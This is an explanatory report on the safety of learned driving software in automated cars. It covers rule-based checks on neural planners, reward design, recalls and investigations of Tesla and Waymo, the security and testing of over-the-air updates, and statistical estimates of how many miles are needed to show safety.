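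### Putting rules around the network

A maker can keep a learned planner and have hand-written software check its plans. In PLUTO, the planner Sonmez and colleagues used in their experiments, a network proposes several paths and gives each a confidence score. A rule-based program simulates the car driving along each path and rates it for comfort, obedience to traffic rules and time to collision. PLUTO combines the two scores to choose a path.

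How much protection the rules provide depends on how the software combines the rule score with the confidence score. Suppose path A has a confidence of 0.9 and a rule score of 0.5, while path B has 0.6 and 0.9. If both scores count equally, the software chooses B, by 1.5 to 1.4. If confidence counts double, it chooses A, by 2.3 to 2.1, even though A's rule score is much lower. A strict fallback would instead reject every path that breaks an essential rule, and brake if none is left. However, it would have to brake only with good reason, because sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

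The checker also cannot choose a path that the network never proposed or protect a pedestrian whom the sensors missed. Codevilla and colleagues make the same point about driving systems built from separate parts. A system that explicitly detects traffic lights should not suffer from the inertia problem, but it cannot recover from a missed detection, and its designers may not have anticipated every obstacle.

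Acerbo and colleagues put the limits into the training instead. Their network plans a path as a smooth curve controlled by a few points. If the points stay inside the lane, so does the curve, provided the lane is nearly straight. The training adds a penalty for each point,

1,000 × log(1 + exp(z)),

where z is how far, in metres, the point lies beyond the limit. Half a metre outside, the penalty is 974. Half a metre inside, it is still 474, so the training pushes points well away from the edge. A network without the penalty drifted out of its lane within seconds in simulation, while the penalised one stayed in.

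A penalty during training only makes violations of the constraints less likely, although the paper describes the constraints as formally guaranteed. The network trained with the penalty still broke a safety limit in three of the artificial test scenarios, where the car ahead was driving close to the slowest speed tested.

### Rewarding lawful driving

A maker can reward the network for safe and lawful driving instead of training it to copy drivers. Huawei, for example, rewarded safety, comfort and progress. But if the car gets one point per metre and loses 50 for running a red light, it scores higher by running the light whenever waiting would lose it more than 50 m of progress. The NAVSIM test prevents such trade-offs for collisions and leaving the road by multiplying the rest of the score by a factor for each. If either factor is zero, the whole score is zero, however much progress the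 car makes. The second version of the test adds factors for traffic lights and driving in the right direction.

Such a reward covers only the laws that engineers have turned into numbers, and a car can earn most of it by driving cautiously. DrivoR with memory could not detect traffic, but it scored 98.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions because it drove slowly and the test was short.

A maker could instead have the software learn the reward from people's judgements of which of two drives was better, but this can reintroduce causal confusion. If passengers prefer the smoother of two drives, and the smoother drives happen to be on wide roads, the software may learn to reward wide roads. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after people had made many comparisons.

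### The case for learned driving

Engineers cannot foresee every situation, and hand-written rules can also fail, so the risks of learned behaviour do not show that engineers should go back to writing every rule by hand. Learned systems can also improve with data from a whole fleet.

Imitation did well in simulation as early as 2019. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and some traffic, Codevilla and colleagues' network completed 90% of its trips. The best of three rival systems, which used intermediate modules or extra training in the simulator, completed 64%. Those systems also contained learned parts, so the test did not compare imitation with hand-written driving software. In dense traffic on a harder test, the network's success rate was only 24%, though the best rival's was 14%. The network's success rate in traffic also varied by up to 42% when Codevilla and colleagues retrained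 it several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. One version crashed more often, while another kept stopping for no reason.

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues judged that their network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. In 2025, Sonmez and colleagues reported that imitation planners had started to beat rule-based ones on nuPlan. One of the planners they credit with this, PLUTO, includes the rule-based check described above, so its success supports combining learning with rules more than it supports learning alone.

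On NAVSIM, DrivoR scores 93.7, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives privileged information about the scene. But DrivoR with memory also beats PDM-Closed, scoring 91.1 without detecting any vehicles. NAVSIM scores therefore cannot establish which kind of planner is safer in traffic.

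## What has gone wrong on public roads?

Regulators have documented several ways automated cars have misbehaved in traffic. Their documents usually establish what the cars did, but seldom whether the software had learned the behaviour or an engineer had written it. In the clearest case, Tesla had specified the behaviour.

### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla sent a release to owners testing Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of its current software. The release let a car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists seven conditions for doing so. The driver had to have enabled the function in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with good enough visibility and no relevant moving cars,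 pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla chose the conditions and the speed for this behaviour. The car had not learned it from human drivers, although trained networks may have detected the other road users.

The cars did what Tesla had specified, but the law requires a full stop. Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and switched the function off with an over-the-air update. It knew of no collisions or injuries, and Musk tweeted that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

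A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling 362,758 cars with the beta software for faults that again included failing to come to a complete stop. Tesla had already disabled the rolling-stop option, so the cause was presumably something else. But Tesla's engineers were still writing much of the driving policy by hand, so this recall is not good evidence that the cars had copied human drivers.

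Musk has since given that explanation for an end-to-end version of the software, saying it had trained on recordings of people, who rarely stop fully at stop signs. This is plausible because imitation learning copies drivers' bad habits along with their good ones, but it is still only Musk's account. The 2022 recall report is not evidence for it, because Tesla wrote the report before releasing any end-to-end version.

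If Musk is right, the later software had no rolling-stop option to switch off, so Tesla would have had to change the training or add a rule outside the network. If one recording in 100 showed a full stop, each of those recordings would have to count 99 times for full stops to make up half the training. Many of those drivers probably stopped because someone was crossing, so the network might learn to stop for cross traffic but still roll through empty junctions. Engineers would need recordings of full stops at empty junctions, which are even rarer. A rule that forces the car to stop at the line would avoid this problem, but it works only if the car detects the stop sign.

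The two causes also need different tests. Engineers can confirm that a programmed option is off by reading the code and trying a few junctions that meet all seven conditions. With a trained network, they would need about 300 approaches in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the car rolls through fewer than one stop sign in 100.

### Red lights and the junction in Joppa

NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and estimates that 2.9 million cars have the software. In most of the reports, the car drove through a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. In others, it went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane.

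Six of the crash reports describe cars that entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some cases, the car seems to have stopped for the light and then driven on while it was still red.

Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, NHTSA concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". It says only that Tesla "has since taken action to address the issue at this intersection".

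Repeated failures at one place suggest that something about the place contributes to them. The cameras may pick out a light that belongs to another lane, the map may link the lane to the wrong signal, or the network may have learned a bad response to that kind of layout. Tesla could have responded by editing the map, adding a rule or retraining the network. NHTSA's wording is consistent with a local change such as a map edit, but does not confirm one. If Tesla changed only the map at Joppa, its cars may still run red lights at similar junctions elsewhere.

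In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due on 19 January. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, Tesla replied that it still had 8,313 records from a keyword search to check by hand and could check about 300 a day. Tesla said that many of them had nothing to do with a traffic violation. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February 2026. That extension is the last step that can be confirmed. At that point, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, and NHTSA had not found a defect.

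Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, but many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it misbehaved. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether an attentive driver has enough time to react, which it could answer without finding out whether the behaviour was learned.

NHTSA's opening document recorded no deaths. Electrek has since reported two fatal crashes in which Tesla says driver assistance was engaged. One car ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). The other crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). It is unclear from either headline whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Neither crash can count as evidence about learned behaviour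 until that and much else is known.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to learn corrections from. But the whole fleet runs the same software, and Waymo has explained one software regression in unusual detail.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were holding up a bus or another priority vehicle, and it had not caused this problem before. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and it then sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was holding up the bus, so the car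 drove on.

Neither part was necessarily faulty by itself. The feature made sense for a public bus trying to pull out, and the new predictions may have been better on average. Waymo does not say whether a trained network makes the predictions, or whether engineers wrote the feature as a rule. The fault could have come from a learned component and a coded one together, so it may not be possible to attribute it to either one alone.

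Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent all 3,067 affected cars an update that stopped them from prioritising the bus's progress over the duty to wait. By then, police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone in these incidents. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after updating the last car.

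The update did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 of them in November, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that at least five came after Waymo had told the district of a fix. Some of the cars involved may still have been waiting for the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents under examination happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, so a delayed update would not explain them.

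The update may not have fixed the fault, or the cars may have passed buses for another reason. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA described the incident that prompted its original investigation, in which a car came out of a side street to the right of the bus. A car in that position might fail to detect the stop arm, in which case changing its priorities would not help. NHTSA intends to determine the causes.

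Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but some violations may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### Police directions

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. Both cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

One recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. According to Waymo's filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

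A hand-written rule could cause this if it kept the car waiting only while the software could detect an officer signalling it to stop. A trained network could do the same, because in most of its examples drivers go when the junction is clear and no officer is in view. Either way, the car has to remember the instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it. Waymo sent out an update between mid-September and 6 November, finishing six months after the crash. The published accounts do not say which part of the software Waymo changed.

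### Closed freeway lanes

The other November recall concerns a problem that Waymo had already tried to fix. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction areas six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 driving systems in June, and resumed the rides in late July with new software (Walford, 2026, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*).

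In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The planning fault (misjudged priorities) and the sensing fault (the unrecognised zone) need different repairs. Waymo does not say how often each occurred or identify a learned cause for either.

The new software did not solve the problem. AutoSpies, citing the later filing, reports that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

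The DMV cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Walford dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but the three entries on 9 November in Waymo's filing look like the same event. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

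Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closures on Route 101. It suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. The California order stands until Waymo shows that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger but does not correct the software. Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

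The counts do not show whether the July software made any difference. Waymo reported 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but it enlarged its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The number of closures the cars came across in each period is also unknown, so the software may have kept cars out of many closures and still missed 11.

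### Why outsiders can seldom identify the cause

The same driving offence can result from a wrong map, a written rule or a trained network. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied three video links. The agency is still deciding whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Even if the videos prove that the cars were speeding, they cannot show why. The cars may have copied human drivers, the map may lack the hours when the lower limit applies, or the cameras may have misread a sign.

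Makers' filings may not help much. A recall report has to describe the defect and the remedy, but the maker can do this without explaining how it built the faulty part. In its school-bus report, Waymo left the field for the cause blank, although it explained a good deal under another heading. Makers can also ask NHTSA to keep documents confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents on NHTSA's page for a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving copes with sun glare, fog and dust. Nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

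NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which Tesla asked for more time to answer, gives a good idea of what an investigator needs. For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation.

| Record that NHTSA requested | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Versions of the driving software and of the local map | Whether the fault began or ended with a change to one of them |
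| The signals, signs and lane markings the car detected | Whether the car misread the road |
| Any conflict between the cameras and the map | Whether bad map data contributed |
| The movement and lane the car planned | Whether it detected a red light correctly but planned to go anyway |
| The driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs | Whether the driver caused the violation or tried to prevent it |
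| Every related change to the software, with the reason for it | Whether Tesla repaired a map, a rule or a network |

The map versions from before and after the repair might be enough to show how Tesla fixed the junction at Joppa. If only the map changed and the cars then stopped for the light, the repair was local.

A car that detects a red light and plans to drive through it has a planning fault, but the timeline can't show whether the fault was learned. To find out, engineers would have to replay the recording from the car's sensors and change one part of the software at a time. If the car stops when they restore an older network and keep all the rules the same, the newer network is at least part of the cause.

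Showing that the network learned the fault from human drivers takes still more work. Engineers would have to remove the suspect recordings, such as those of drivers rolling through stop signs, retrain the network and compare the two versions. They should repeat this several times, since Codevilla and colleagues found that networks trained on identical data can drive quite differently. Only the maker has the recordings and the computers to do it. NHTSA asked Tesla about all its tests and simulations related to the fault, but did not ask for the training data.

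### How common are these failures?

Recalls and investigations cover failures, so they can't be used to judge how much driving went well. The most favourable comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, which says that its cars have 80% fewer crashes causing injury, 91% fewer causing serious injury, and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to a December 2025 BGR article. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the comparison is less reliable the more the human drivers' roads differ from Waymo's. The company had opened its freeway rides to the public only the month before the article, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways.

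The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in 2025, as the company put more of them on the road. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the cars there must have driven more than three times as far as the year before. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past record, so it supports the claim that the cars are improving but does not test whether they are safer than human drivers.

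Crash rates also leave out most of the behaviour in this section. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses at least 12 times in autumn 2025 without hitting anyone, so those violations did not raise the crash rate. They were still dangerous, because in one Austin case the car drove on while a pupil was crossing the road.

The rate of closed-lane violations should be measured against the number of closed lanes the cars encountered. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Walford, so the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November come to fewer than one in 250,000 trips. But many of those trips never used a freeway, and very few can have come to a closed lane. If the cars encountered 1,000 closures in that time, they got about one in 90 wrong, which would be alarming near a road crew. Waymo knows the actual number of closures or could estimate it, and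 the DMV would have good reason to ask for it.

The public figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate for Tesla's software. NHTSA's 58 incidents amount to about one for every 50,000 cars with the software, but many owners never report a violation, and the cars spend an unknown share of their time with the software engaged. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of miles driven each month with the system on and off. A crash rate based on those miles would measure the software and its supervising driver together, so the software could make many mistakes and still look safe if drivers caught most of them. For this reason, the rate should not be compared directly with Waymo's.

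## How does an over-the-air update change a car, and how is the change tested?

Waymo tried to stop its cars from passing school buses by sending them an *over-the-air update*, which is new software that a car receives wirelessly, without a workshop visit. An update can change one number in a settings file or replace the whole driving policy, and the owner may see much the same on-screen message either way.

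### From the maker to the car

A car contains many small computers, called control units, for parts such as the brakes, cameras and screen. Engineers build an update by packing a unit's program, settings and any trained networks into a file called an image. Some images come from suppliers. In an example from Uptane, a security standard for vehicle updates, a supplier finishes new software for a brake control unit, signs the image and delivers it to the carmaker. The carmaker records any other images in the car that the new one depends on or conflicts with.

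A digital signature is a number that the maker calculates from the file with a secret key. The car checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that Uptane uses two stores of signed information. One lists every available image and uses keys that the maker keeps offline. The other lists the images each car should install and uses keys on a connected server. An intruder who takes over that server still cannot sign their own software.

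After the download, the car calculates the image's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the signed value. Uptane also guards against attackers who try to reinstall an old version, such as one with a known security hole.

A control unit with enough storage writes the new software version alongside the old one, which keeps running in the meantime. The unit activates the update by restarting from the new version, and it can return to the old one if the new one fails to start. A unit with room for only one version has to overwrite it, so another computer in the car keeps a backup.

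*Update Designing critical software systems for resilience* (2019), a presentation by the mapping company HERE, describes a process in which the car checks that conditions are suitable before installing an update, then verifies the result and reports it to the maker. If the installation fails, the car returns to a safe condition, and a workshop deals with any car that cannot complete the update.

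These checks show that the car has installed the right file, but not that the car drives well with the new software. Makers can limit the harm from a bad release by sending it to a small share of the cars first and watching for complaints, crashes and unusual takeovers before sending it to the rest. If they find a serious fault, they can stop the release and restore the old version.

Releasing an update to a small share of cars first catches only common faults. In 2026, Tesla's firmware 2026.8.6 delayed the rear camera image when drivers shifted into reverse. NewsGhana's *Tesla Recalls 218,000 Vehicles Over Rearview Camera Delay* reports that the recall covered 218,868 cars, and that Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be connected. That is about one claim or report for every 7,500 cars. At that rate, a first release to 1% of the cars would have produced 0.3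 claims or reports on average, with a 75% chance of none.

### Settings, maps, rules and models

*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey, distinguishes updates to a car's operating system and core software from updates to applications, such as entertainment and navigation. To predict how a car will drive, it is more useful to know which of the following an update changes.

| What changes | Example | What a comparison of the old and new files shows |
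|---|---|---|
| A setting | Tesla switches off rolling stops | Which function is off, or which limit has a new value |
| A map | Tesla adds a place to its list of exceptions | Which places have new data |
| A written rule | Waymo puts stopping for a school bus ahead of letting the bus proceed | Which condition or priority is different |
| A trained model | A maker retrains its driving policy on takeovers | Which numbers are different, and by how much |

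Tesla introduced rolling stops with firmware 2020.40.4.10 and disabled them from 2021.44.30.15 onwards, according to its recall report to NHTSA. An engineer could tell from a car's version number whether the option was available. A rule's effects are harder to judge from the software files alone. For example, Waymo's feature for letting buses proceed caused no trouble with school buses until a different part of the software changed.

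How much an update changes a trained model's file is almost no guide to how much it changes the car's driving. For example, a tiny network might multiply a measurement x by 2 and then by 3. If retraining changes the 2 to 6 and the 3 to 1, both numbers are very different, but the output is still 6x.

Suppose a car brakes when its network's score for "pedestrian ahead" is above 0.50, and retraining raises the threshold to 0.55. The car behaves as before in nearly every scene, but it no longer brakes for a person in dim light who scores 0.52. Retraining can change millions of such numbers at once, so engineers have to run the old and new versions on the same scenes to find out what has changed.

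### FSD Beta 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta to a limited group of owners. The cars began to give false collision warnings, and some braked hard by themselves. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* reports that some drivers experienced constant emergency braking even at a safe distance from the car in front, and that people online called the release "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

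NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla submitted, explains the cause. The driving computer has two chips, and one sleeps when the car is parked in Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders, or Summon Standby Mode. With the new firmware, 2021.36.5.2, the link between the chips could fail as the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on one chip then ran less consistently, and the software sometimes calculated a negative speed for other vehicles.

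A wrong speed estimate can make a car brake even when the distance estimate is right. Suppose a car follows another 40 metres behind at the same speed, so the gap stays constant. If the software briefly calculates that the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, it predicts a crash in two seconds and brakes.

Tesla acted quickly. Its report gives this timeline:

- On the morning of Sunday 24 October, customers began to report false warnings and braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both.
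- By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction, version 2021.36.5.3. They tested it overnight.
- On Monday, Tesla began sending out the new version and switched the warnings and braking back on in cars that had installed it.
- On Tuesday, it decided on a recall. As NHTSA has explained in a statement that InsideEVs quotes, a maker must file a recall notice even if it corrects a safety defect over the air.

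Tesla first filed the report on 29 October. The copy published by NHTSA lists 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the correction. The amended report of 22 December lists 11,728 cars, all corrected by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

The withdrawal also left cars unable to brake automatically for real hazards, because their emergency braking was switched off. Tesla presumably judged that braking without cause in front of other traffic was worse.

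The recall report does not attribute the fault to the training of the networks. The networks could have passed every test on recorded video and still failed in a car that had just been woken. To find this fault before release, testers would have had to park cars in Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, wake them, and drive them near other vehicles.

### A brake fault that needed a long hill

Tesla's fault was so common that about one owner in 300 reported it within two days. Volvo's faulty brake software of 2025 was much harder to notice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traces the fault to version 3.5.14, which Volvo released on 25 April. The affected cars include 12 electric EC40s built between April and October 2024, so they must have received this version after leaving the production line.

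The fault affected plug-in hybrids in a driving mode called B and electric cars in One Pedal Drive. Both modes slow the car when the driver releases the accelerator. According to InsideEVs, the brakes could fail completely after a car had coasted downhill in one of these modes for at least 1 minute 40 seconds without the driver touching either pedal. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 km in that time. A test driver would meet these conditions only on a long descent, and only without braking for that long.

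Volvo filed the recall on 12 June, 48 days after the release. By then NHTSA knew of one serious incident, captured on video. Volvo sent the correction over the air, but about 1,000 of the 11,469 cars still lacked it on 15 July. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) lists 11,328 cars as repaired by 7 January, leaving 141 unrepaired. A maker can release a repair in a day, but some drivers will keep using the faulty version for months.

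Volvo's update did not change a learned driving policy, but a regression in a learned policy can be just as hard to find if it appears only under a similarly rare combination of circumstances.

### What each test can miss

The cheapest test before release is to replay recorded drives. Engineers feed the sensor data to the new software and compare its plans with those of the old version or with what the driver did. They can test thousands of scenes overnight, including every takeover they have recorded.

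The recording is no longer a reliable guide once the new software would have acted differently. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain this with a safety monitor that either allows the car's plan or intervenes. If it allows the plan and the car hits something, the monitor was clearly wrong. If it brakes and nothing happens, the car may have avoided a crash or braked for no reason. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have behaved, and the answer depends on the assumptions they make.

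Their paper also shows why the records need to distinguish between types of failure. In one invented log, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervening needlessly twice and failing to intervene when needed twice. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would look the same if all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when their approach seems cautious.

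Closed-loop simulation avoids part of the replay problem, but the simulated road users may not react as real ones do, and the simulated images may leave out the glare or dirt that interferes with a camera. A simulation on office computers also leaves out faults in the car's hardware, such as a chip that fails to start up properly.

A maker can run the new model in customers' cars alongside the old one. The new model receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the old one keeps control. This exposes the new software to real weather, roads and hardware at little risk. The test might have caught Tesla's fault, because engineers would have seen emergency braking commands from cars that were following others at a steady distance. But running two models at once changes how the chips share their work, so a timing fault might appear or disappear.

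When a new model runs silently, its mistakes don't affect where the car goes. The old model or the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so errors that would compound if the new model were in control look small each time. Silent running also produces many disagreements between the old and new models. If they disagree about braking once every 1,000 km, a fleet that covers 10 million km sends back 10,000 cases, and somebody has to decide which model was right in each one.

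Engineers can test the whole car only by driving it with the new software in control. Test drivers prevent crashes by taking over, so engineers still have to work out afterwards what the car would have done. Test drives are also slow and expensive, and the testers may not drive where and how customers do.

### How many clean miles are enough?

Suppose that a car fails at a rate of F per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

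(1 − F)ⁿ.

Testers usually want to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run more than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is small. After n clean miles, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. To show a rate below one failure per million miles, a car needs about 3 million clean miles. If it fails once during the test, it needs about 4.7 million miles in total.

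In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet could drive 3 million miles in 50 days.

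Customers accumulate miles much faster than that. If each of the 11,728 cars with FSD Beta 10.3 had used the software for 30 miles a day, they would have covered 3 million miles in under nine days. This makes it tempting for a carmaker to leave the last stage of testing to customers, who then carry the risk. The number of miles driven without incident would also depend partly on how well customers supervised the software.

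The formula holds only if the failure rate stays the same and the test roads represent the roads where people will use the car. Three million miles without a failure on motorways provide little evidence of how the car behaves near a school bus. Every update also changes the car, so the failure rate measured before the update may no longer apply.

### Do the old version's miles count?

A maker that restarts its mileage count after each monthly update may never reach 3 million miles, let alone 275 million. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, note that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or discard it.

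Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, also calculate how far a car must drive to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, but they let the assessor start with some confidence in the design. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The car must then drive 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the car must drive 476 million miles without a death.

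Now the maker updates the car after 69 million clean miles. The table shows how many more clean miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| Certain | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one. Zhao and colleagues always calculate with the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's stated views. At 80%, these beliefs assign a 70% probability that both versions are excellent, 10% that both are only just acceptable, and 20% that the old version is excellent but the new one falls short.

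The 69 million miles driven with the old version cut the 10% roughly in half, because a car at the limit would probably have caused a death by then. Only miles driven with the new version can reduce the 20%, because an excellent old version would have gone that far without a death whatever the new one is like. By the same formula, about 93 million old-version miles without a death would be enough by themselves at 99% confidence, but no number of them would be enough at 80%.

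This calculation also doesn't count the new version's own good design in its favour, which is why testing it from scratch can look easier. An assessor with separate evidence about that design should include it.

Confidence of 99% is easy to justify for a map edit at one junction, but much harder for a retrained driving policy, which may handle some situations worse than the previous version did.

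An assessor who is certain that the new version is better still cannot simply carry over their beliefs about the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that doing so gives optimistic predictions. Suppose the old software is equally likely to have never failed at a certain kind of junction or to have failed there one time in ten. In the new software, the fault is either absent or causes a failure one time in 100. The new version passes 100 of these junctions in a row.

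An assessor who uses the old beliefs will now think a fault that shows up one time in ten is almost impossible, and will expect a failure rate of about 0.000003. With the right beliefs, the expected rate is about 0.0027, roughly a thousand times higher. The smaller fault does less harm, but it could easily have not shown up in 100 junctions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied a related method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The software stayed the same, and they left updates to future work.

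A maker can also use evidence of safety to set the pace of a release. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues in which the maker expands the fleet in stages, and safe operation at each stage supports a claim about safety for a limited period ahead. Few people are exposed while the evidence is weak. The method works best when the software stays the same, so a maker that updates every few weeks may have to choose between improving the software and finding out how safe it is.

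### The driver on the morning after

After supervising a car for some months, a driver knows, for example, that it handles a particular roundabout well but hesitates at a certain bridge, and they pay more attention at the bridge. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) describes this knowledge as a mental model, which the driver builds over long experience and corrects by comparing what the car does with what they expected.

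An overnight update can make the driver's expectations of the car wrong before the driver has seen anything to correct them. Suppose the new version fails one time in 20 at a junction where the old one never did. A commuter who passes it ten times in a working week has a 60% chance of seeing no failure, and by the second week may be relying on the car there as much as before. Conversely, if the update fixes the hesitation at the bridge, the driver may keep taking over there out of habit and send the maker recordings of a problem it has already solved.

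Some owners test each update themselves. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla drivers, one user of FSD Beta described trying every release on the same sections of road. If the software did something really bad several times on one section, they stopped using it there until the next release. Another user mostly stopped using the software when a release was bad in their area. Retesting is sensible, but it finds only failures that happen often on the chosen roads. It also means owners use the software where they expect it might fail.

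The interviewees had chosen to use test software and were willing to talk about it. Many ordinary owners may not know that an update has changed how the car drives. The study is based on interviews, so it cannot show how quickly drivers notice a change or whether they watch the road more closely after an update.

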